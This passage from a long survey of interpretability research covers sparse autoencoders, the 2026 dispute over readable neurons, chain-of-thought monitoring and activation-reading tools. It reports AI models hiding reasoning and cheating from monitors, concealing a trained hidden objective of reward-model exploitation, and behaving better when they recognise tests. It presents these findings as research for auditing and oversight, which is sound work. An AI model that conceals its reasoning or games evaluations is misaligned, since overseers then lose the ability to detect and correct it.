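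In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues questioned the evidence that the features were interpretable. They trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were random rather than learned, and an automatic scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Bricken's team had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of its small model. The team found many features that responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature", and others that made little sense to human readers.

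These two results are consistent because a random network's activations, like those of the random version of BERT, still carry information about the input words. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "file", and an automatic scorer will rate it highly because it is easy to describe. This makes high scores of this kind poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The steering experiments provide better evidence, since clamping features in a random network would not make it produce text about being a bridge.

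### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of the method can fairly object that most of these comparisons started with a concept somebody had already named. Researchers can usually collect examples of a named concept, and a probe or a difference in means is then easy to compute. An autoencoder doesn't need such examples, and Templeton and colleagues argued that it can find associations researchers would not have thought to look for, which may matter most for safety. In one of their deception experiments, a feature for internal conflict was unexpectedly active.

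They also cited a network that had learned the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that meant "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", but the network tracked which pieces belonged to the player whose turn it was and which belonged to the opponent. The researchers had missed this simple representation because they assumed the network tracked color, and the argument was that an autoencoder would not have started with that assumption. But avoiding researchers' assumptions is useful only if the method then finds the features, and Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that an autoencoder trained on an Othello network found only 9 of 180 features of the board.

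Sparse autoencoders find many real features, some of which change a model's behaviour as their names predict, but they are a poor choice for detecting or controlling a concept that one can already describe. Bricken and colleagues had a larger hope for them, which failed. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which an autoencoder would return if its list were long enough. They had noticed that longer lists split features up. A list of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a list of 4,096 had three and a longer one had many more. On their view, a short list is a summary of the full one.

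Later work makes it hard to treat any list of features as the model's own. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points and found that, in one case, only about 30 percent of the features matched. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that no finite group of standard autoencoder features can pick out certain concepts exactly by being active together. Each feature divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, so the region where several are active at once has no dents or holes. If the examples of one concept form a ring around the examples of another, any such region that covers the ring also covers the middle. The theorem does not establish how often real concepts are arranged like this.

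Even with a complete list of features, the procedure claim would still hold until someone explained the weights between them. When features overlap, the weight between two of them may be a side effect of the overlap and serve no purpose in the computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, called these interference weights "a central issue" in getting from explaining single answers to understanding a model more broadly.

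Jørgensen and Hansen wrote in 2026 that optimism about sparse autoencoders had faded, but Anthropic was still using them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described them as "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Its researchers typically start from a conversation in which a model did something worrying, look for the features that were active, and use them to monitor other conversations or to draw circuits. They complained that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features are "boring" because they track grammar or the choice of a particular word.

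As one remedy, researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In a test on a small open model, a chatbot had wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The usual features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest new feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles. The new features picked out a particular turn from a set of ten 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the usual features. But a language model acting as judge preferred the new features 77 percent of the time as a description of what had happened in the turn.

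## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought a network's neurons were too tangled to study. Nick Cammarata had helped establish that view as a co-author of "Zoom In". On 15 October 2026 he withdrew it in a 26,000-word essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". Cammarata now thinks that people can understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, and that he and his colleagues misread the evidence that had convinced them otherwise. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, the claim that neurons are unreadable is as false for language models as for image networks, and researchers have spent years using sparse autoencoders to interpret models whose neurons they could have studied directly.

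### The cat, the car and the retrained network

Much of the early evidence came from the image network InceptionV1, including a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now says that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. His team considered and rejected explanations of this sort in 2020. A shared V might explain how one neuron came to respond to both, but anyone tracing a particular response would still have to find out whether a cat or a car caused it.

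His other correction is more persuasive. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network had too few neurons and stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. "Zoom In" introduced superposition with this circuit. But storing the car there is useful only if something recovers it, and Cammarata now reports that nothing does. He never saw another such circuit, and he knows of no other published example. Losing this example removes the main evidence that this network used superposition, but it doesn't refute superposition itself, since Anthropic's toy model showed that small networks can use it.

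The OpenAI team could interpret almost nothing in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the network's design, which he says made the later layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time, which made the problem look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same training data, but with design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

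He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small one, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. This counts against superposition as an explanation of these networks, because a network with too few neurons should start mixing unrelated things in the same neuron, but the neurons in the small versions were only less specific.

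A modern design does not guarantee readable neurons, however. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) show a neuron in the last layer of DINOv2, a much newer image network, that responds most strongly to several unrelated kinds of picture. They trace which neurons in the layer below caused each response, then split the neuron into parts, each with its own group of inputs. The parts' activations add up exactly to the original's, so the network's answers stay the same. In several networks, the parts were more coherent than the original neurons. One mixed neuron is compatible with a claim about most neurons, but the improvement across several networks suggests that the original neurons did combine responses that could be separated.

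### How a neuron might acquire odd meanings

Cammarata thinks that a neuron's original response branches into related ones during training, and that these branch again, a process he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a researcher who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

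Recursive generalization differs from superposition in its explanation of why things share a neuron. Under superposition, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so researchers learn almost nothing from the one they find. Recursive generalization holds that the grouping results from how the neuron developed, which researchers can check by following the neuron through training. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked.

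The weakness is that people are very good at finding connections, and almost any two things share something, such as a V shape. Leavitt and Morcos criticized this sort of reliance on intuition in 2020. A stricter test would mix a neuron's offshoots with those of other neurons and ask a judge who doesn't know which is which to pick out the neuron's own. If recursive generalization is common, the judge should do much better than chance.

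### From 0 out of 14 to 90 percent

For language models, Cammarata sets his own estimate beside two results from 2023.

| Model | How researchers judged the neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model (Anthropic, 2023) | A person rated how well one hypothesis fitted a neuron's responses | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
| GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2023) | GPT-4 described each neuron, then predicted its activations from the description | About 1.7 percent interpretable, on the most generous measure |
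| Qwen3-32B (Cammarata, 2026) | Preliminary audits estimated how many main jobs each neuron "pole" has | About 90 percent have one |

These results measure different things, so they don't show a rise from 1.7 to 90 percent. The Anthropic result is a median, so it shows that at least half of the sampled neurons scored zero, but not how many were clear. The OpenAI result, from a project that Cammarata started, depends on GPT-4's skill as well as on the neurons, because a neuron with a simple meaning would still fail if GPT-4 described it badly. The 2026 figure comes from counting each neuron's jobs, and a neuron can count as having one job even if it has small related offshoots. The models also differ, since Anthropic's had to do everything in a single layer, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32 billion parameters.

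The unit also changed. A neuron in AlexNet turns negative totals into zero, but a neuron in most recent language models multiplies two numbers, a gate g and a second value u:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If g is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when u is 2 and about −7.9 when u is −2. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's list for that token. Positive and negative activations therefore push the model in opposite directions, and each of the two signs is called a pole.

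Counting clean poles makes a network look more readable than counting clean neurons does. For example, a neuron that responded to ships when positive and to tax law when negative would have two clean poles but two unrelated meanings. If 90 percent of poles were clean and the two poles of each neuron were independent, only 81 percent of neurons would have two clean poles. Counting poles is still reasonable for reading a network, because the sign of an activation shows which meaning applies.

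Whether a neuron seems readable depends most on how weak a response has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. In a hypothetical sample, this neuron is active on 1,000 tokens, with a highest activation of 10 and only 20 activations above 5. A researcher who examines everything above half the maximum reads 20 passages, probably all about the Titanic. Another who examines the top tenth of responses reads 100 and may well conclude that the neuron has three separate meanings.

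Cammarata acknowledges all this in a long note. The figure also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. When he considered only strong activations, in fairly small samples, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. His tools sometimes made neurons look worse than they were. The one he used on the Titanic neuron covered only earlier words, so it didn't show that some of the "unrelated" responses came just before the word "boat". He doesn't think a single score matters much, but kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

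According to *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the field moved away from neurons partly because lists of them had no stated threshold and the readings did not carry over from one study to the next. Until someone applies the same test to all three models, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from the networks and how much from the people and programs reading them.

### Whether the weak activations matter

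Ignoring weak responses is justified only if the model can work without them. A few weeks later, Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In such a model, many neurons are grouped into "experts", and a router sends each token to only a few experts. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts (7.8 percent) and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

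Most of the network's performance depends on the strong activations, so a researcher who reads only those is not just choosing the easy cases. But a small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss on some categories, as Zhou's group found when it switched off a neuron that responds to beds.

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures came from that one model. Researchers who post as inneratom-ai therefore tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). They measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons, and these included four families with models of different sizes.

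| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 percent, but the largest has about 36 times as many neurons in total.

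People can ignore a larger share of the activations in a larger model, but anyone who wants to follow everything the model does with one token has twenty times as much to read. Neither number measures whether the neurons are understandable, since a model could need very few neurons and all of them could be incomprehensible.

The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8 percent did not count a "shared expert," which processes every token and which Goodfire had left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together would have required keeping only 12 percent.

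Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert mostly one kind of token, the expert's neurons will seem specialised because they rarely receive anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, and the result may not hold there because the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

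### Naming, predicting and explaining

People in this dispute use words like "readable" and "understand" for at least three things: naming what excites a neuron, predicting how the neuron affects the model's output, and explaining a whole behaviour through the neurons that produce it.

Researchers have had the most success with naming neurons. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The first test is fairly easy, though, because the description "Colorado" would be enough to pass it even if the neuron responded equally to Utah.

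A month earlier, Korznikov and colleagues had scored only 60.5 percent on a similar test of their ordinary model, using descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old language model. The gap between 60.5 and 95 percent could come from the networks, the more thorough agents or the choice of passages, and these two experiments aren't enough to separate the causes.

A neuron's name may be correct but leave out what the neuron does in the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which in November 2026 still described individual neurons as often polysemantic, sets a further test for claims that part of a network represents a concept. Raising or lowering that part's activation should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

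Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had guessed, token by token, from a description of the neuron. These values undid 73 percent of the reversible damage from switching the neuron off. The researchers also grouped each neuron's responses by which other parts of the network caused them and which parts used the result. Most neurons had only one role or one dominant role. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second role involving tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

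The best new argument that neurons are readable comes from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. But in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

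Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally stand for related concepts. On this evidence, Pierre Baldi was right that a remembered phone number has no single location, but a fact spread across many neurons may still be readable because the individual neurons can have meaning.

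It remains uncertain how useful this is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such classifiers had also beaten sparse autoencoders. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model.

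Researchers can also easily mistake a neuron that predicts a behaviour for one that causes it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined the idea that a small set of neurons produces a language model's false statements. When many neurons carry nearly the same information, a method that rewards short lists will keep a few and drop the rest more or less arbitrarily. The resulting list may predict errors very well, but a different list might have done so too.

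Researchers have made the least progress in explaining whole behaviours, although this work began before Cammarata's essay. In November 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, who had also worked on AxBench, and two colleagues. They found that circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. This undercut the main practical reason for replacing the neurons before drawing a circuit, almost a year before the public argument. One of the neuron circuits makes a verb agree with its subject.

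Arora and colleagues started from behaviours they had chosen, whereas Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter together. One group of six, in six different layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Switching off those six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. When the researchers instead kept the six, along with four neurons that matter for nearly everything, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the probability changed by only 0.08. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, so they seem to produce the behaviour jointly, with no single neuron essential.

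The researchers found thousands of groups of neurons like this, including some for closing brackets, copying a file name or multiplying numbers. Without its multiplication group, the model completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. But on new prompts, the groups explained the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers only 10.3 percent of the time, and of at least twelve layers 3.3 percent of the time. The other prompts may involve computations that are spread over too many neurons, or the search may have missed some groups. This study also comes from Goodfire, so it is hard to dismiss as hostile.

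### Where superposition may remain

Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of superposition, partly agrees with Cammarata. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little or no superposition in the neurons of a typical well-trained transformer, but expects it in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The residual stream needs compression more because it has to carry whatever earlier layers pass to later ones. Linsefors argues that if the neurons also used superposition, the false signals would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

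Some evidence from toy models supports the same conclusion. One small network had seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, which looked like superposition in the neurons themselves. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs in its training task. The advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

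If Linsefors is right, the connections between neurons will still be hard to interpret even if Cammarata is right about the neurons themselves. A neuron for "Titanic" would get its input from a list of numbers in which many features overlap, and it would add its output to the same list. To explain a behaviour, researchers would still have to work out which later neurons respond to which signals, and which connections are only interference.

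### The replies

The essay drew great enthusiasm online, where one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Specialists were less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. He said this before Goodfire's companion paper came out. "A hunch" now seems too harsh for the claim that many neurons have a main function, though it may still be fair for the claim that recursive generalization is the reason.

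Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His team at Google DeepMind had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025. By that standard, readable neurons are valuable when they outperform simpler tools, which they usually haven't done so far in detecting harmful text.

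Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was the most critical. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Describing each in twenty words would take about 27 million words, or one word for every thousand parameters. Someone could write every description correctly and still know very little about how the neurons combine. Hilton's organisation also wants explanations that can help predict a model's behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of using the algorithm a model has learned to estimate how often it will do something catastrophic, without a single example of it doing so.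 A list of what excites each neuron falls far short of that. "Inner workings" have no agreed unit, so 0.01 percent is best read as an expert's way of saying "hardly any".

A related objection concerns the text on which researchers test their descriptions of neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that people took up this kind of research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary web pages may fail on the unusual prompt that triggers such behaviour. The post also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

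Cammarata has a commercial interest in the answer, because Goodfire sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata was retracting his own best-known findings. He has since said that some readers took his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. "LLMs are not already clean" announces a labelling study that will test his 90 percent figure.

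## Written reasoning, audits and monitors in frontier models

Companies that run language models need to know why a model did something strange and whether it will behave with customers as it did in testing. They seldom need to know what every neuron does. They first looked for answers in what the models wrote, then turned to the models' activations as the writing became less informative.

### Reasoning that anyone can read

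A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. This training makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward, in this case usually for a correct answer. Other companies soon released similar reasoning models. For a while these models seemed to refute the decision claim, since anyone who wondered why a model had reached an answer could simply read the reasoning above it.

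But a model's written reasoning might not describe what the model did. Claude 3.5 Haiku had explained a sum by describing how it carried the 1, although its features showed a different method. In spring 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or a note that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and R1's in 39 percent. Further reinforcement learning raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and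 20 percent on a harder set.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. In some cases, a model gave the same answer when asked whether A is bigger than B and whether B is bigger than A, and supported it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

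The 25 percent figure is easy to overinterpret, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out and so has no need to mention the hint. In August 2025 the evaluation organisation METR tested hints that were useful only after some calculation, and the models nearly always wrote the calculation down. The low rates therefore show that a chain of thought leaves out things the model can do without writing them down, which matters a great deal if those things include cheating.

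Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) built their case on this difference in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint statement by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere. They pointed out that a transformer computes each token's activations from the bottom layer to the top, and can pass results from the upper layers back to the lower ones only by writing a token and reading it in again. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the text. The model learned ordinary usage from human writing and tends to keep to it, although it could in principle give words private meanings. An automatic monitor that reads the chain of thought may then catch a model planning something harmful, and some models had made this easy by writing "Let's hack".

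The statement called this opportunity fragile. More reinforcement learning might make the written reasoning drift away from readable English, and new designs might let a model reason at length without writing at all. Training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning could also teach it to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI had already penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues asked companies to measure how well their models can be monitored, publish the results and take them into account before training or releasing a model. They also warned that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model could do the task without written reasoning.

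*Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. For example, if a chain of thought gave four true reasons for refusing a loan but left out that the applicant's postcode also influenced the decision, a monitor looking for discrimination would miss it.

The warning about fragility soon came true. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training a model specifically to keep its reasoning informative helped in several settings, including with models whose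 monitorability had already deteriorated. Nobody has yet established how well the gain lasts under further training or when a model is trying to evade the monitor.

### Asking a second model about the activations

If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, people have to examine its activations instead. The methods in the previous sections find parts, such as neurons, features or circuits, which a person then has to interpret. Researchers have recently tried training another language model to read and interpret the activations.

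Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several language models to answer questions about the original's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question in plain English and a few placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the original model to the oracle's own:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here h is the oracle's list of numbers at that position, v is the list from the original model, and the bars stand for length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it, so that activations from any source have a similar strength.

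The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the original model's instructions, such as what tone it was told to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on tasks quite different from the training, using models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave players clues to a secret word such as "moon" but never said it. Working from activations in which the word had not appeared, the oracle named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The margin was smaller on a task with hidden instructions, at 59 percent against 52 percent. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks, including methods that rely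 only on conversation with the model.

These results are impressive for a tool that had never been trained on activations from a secret-keeping model, but a user who doesn't know the secret cannot tell which fifth of the answers are correct. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty. Even a correct answer may be uninteresting, because activations contain a good deal of information about the preceding text. An oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, as anyone who read the text could.

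Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to correct these faults. They had a language model cut a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle had to answer it from the activations of the first half. This and three smaller changes raised its score on their own set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and made its answers less vague. It still often invented things. For the secret words, they asked each question ten times and kept only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on. Of these, 94.3 percent were right, compared with 46.6 percent of unfiltered answers, but only 19.4 percent of the questions were left with an answer. They also conceded that a person could often learn as much by reading the chain of thought.

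### A round trip from numbers to words and back

An oracle answers only what somebody thinks to ask, and the question gives it something to guess from. Researchers at Anthropic removed the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two more copies of the language model they wanted to study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs z. The second, the reconstructor, gets only those paragraphs and has to produce the original activation. Training reduces

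L = average of |h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Both copies learn at once. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes.

The usual score is one minus the ratio of L to the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

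This objective doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even in English, so the two models could score very well by developing a private code. Some early runs produced garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers made this less likely by first training both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text snippets. They then checked for a code by shuffling the paragraphs' bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

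It is harder to check whether the words are correct, because nobody has a list of what an activation contains, so the researchers used several indirect tests. In cases where the right answer was known, such as a user's occupation that could be inferred from the conversation, the explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83 to 86 percent on one classification task). The researchers also counted false statements about the text the model had been reading, which anyone can check. They found many, and further training did not reduce the number. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The general theme was right more often than the details, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. These rules of thumb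 come from claims about the text, and it is a guess that they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

Editing an explanation gives a more direct test. The team returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the explanation at the line break, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two results to alter Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and Claude wrote of a hunger "like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other attempts produced a garbled line.

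In a second experiment, Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and altered the activations to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the mouse experiment, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the set-up and could not be reproduced through the public version of the model.

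The most useful result so far concerned a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. The explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, as though the user's first language were Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, looked for such examples, and found them. A wrong explanation would have been very unlikely to lead them to the faulty data. It would also have been hard to find the data with an oracle, since nobody would have thought to ask it whether the user's first language was Russian.

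### The auditing game

Ordinarily, nobody can score an investigation of a model, because nobody knows what there is to find. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that avoided this problem by deliberately training a hidden behaviour into a model. They trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then taught the model to exploit most of those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the invented study said that reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

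Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing about its hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This was the best demonstration until then that experts could find a concealed objective in a language model, but it doesn't show that they needed interpretability to do it. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained the invented study. Later experiments, in which AI agents did the auditing, made the data look more important. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on text that included the planted documents and failed with one trained on text that didn't, so the autoencoder may have served mainly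 as a way to search the documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game without the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent with the new tool found the root cause in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without it, even with other interpretability tools. In successful attempts, the agent typically asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and then found an explanation describing this as a known bias of reward models.

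Activations can reveal an objective that the model conceals, but six in seven attempts still failed, even though the model had only one planted fault. The result also depended on reading the right layer. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor relying on it would have found odd habits without their cause. When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they did well by searching alone, and the new tool did not improve their results. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages and looked there.

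### Models that recognise a test

These audits address the fear that a model will behave well only while someone is watching. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, made this a practical problem. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the model scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, which seemed to show that the company had solved alignment. But the model was also much better than earlier ones at recognising the tests.

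Anthropic's researchers compared Sonnet's activations on prompts that indicated a test with those on prompts that indicated a real user. This gave them a direction, in the same way as the difference in means in AxBench. Subtracting it from the activations made the model less likely to treat a test as a test. It then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the scenarios, so part of its good record had come from recognising them. (Pushing a model's activations about can also damage it, and some of the extra misbehaviour might come from that.)

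Nanda took the episode as a lesson about method. In his view, the researchers had learned something important for safety from a subtraction that takes minutes, while years of ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing. That slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed. Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5 also describes features for fake or suspicious content that became more active on such tests during training, which helped the researchers decide what to suppress.

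Natural language autoencoders later gave a rough measure of how common this is. For each conversation, the researchers took 50 tokens from Opus 4.6's response and counted the model as aware of a test if the explanation for at least one token indicated awareness. On a test of whether Claude destroys files while programming, they counted it as aware in 16 percent of cases, although it never wrote that it suspected anything. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and some explanations mentioned the benchmark by name. On real conversations with users, it was below 1 percent.

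With 50 chances per conversation, even an error rate of one in a thousand would flag about 5 percent of conversations, so the contrast with real use is more informative than the rates alone. The rates also fell, as expected, when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more natural. But in a scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than Claude had expressed in writing, because the 50 tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model has not noticed it is being tested.

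### From complete explanations to useful ones

By 2025, researchers who had hoped to explain networks completely were changing their plans. In May, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, known as one of the main advocates of interpretability, published an essay titled "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". Many had hoped to one day list everything a model represents and confirm that deception was not on the list. Nanda argued that this was out of reach because every method leaves part of the activations unexplained, and a deceptive plan might be in that part. He didn't think behavioural tests were reliable either, since a capable model could fake good behaviour. He recommended using both, along with other safeguards, so that a deceptive model would have to get past all of them.

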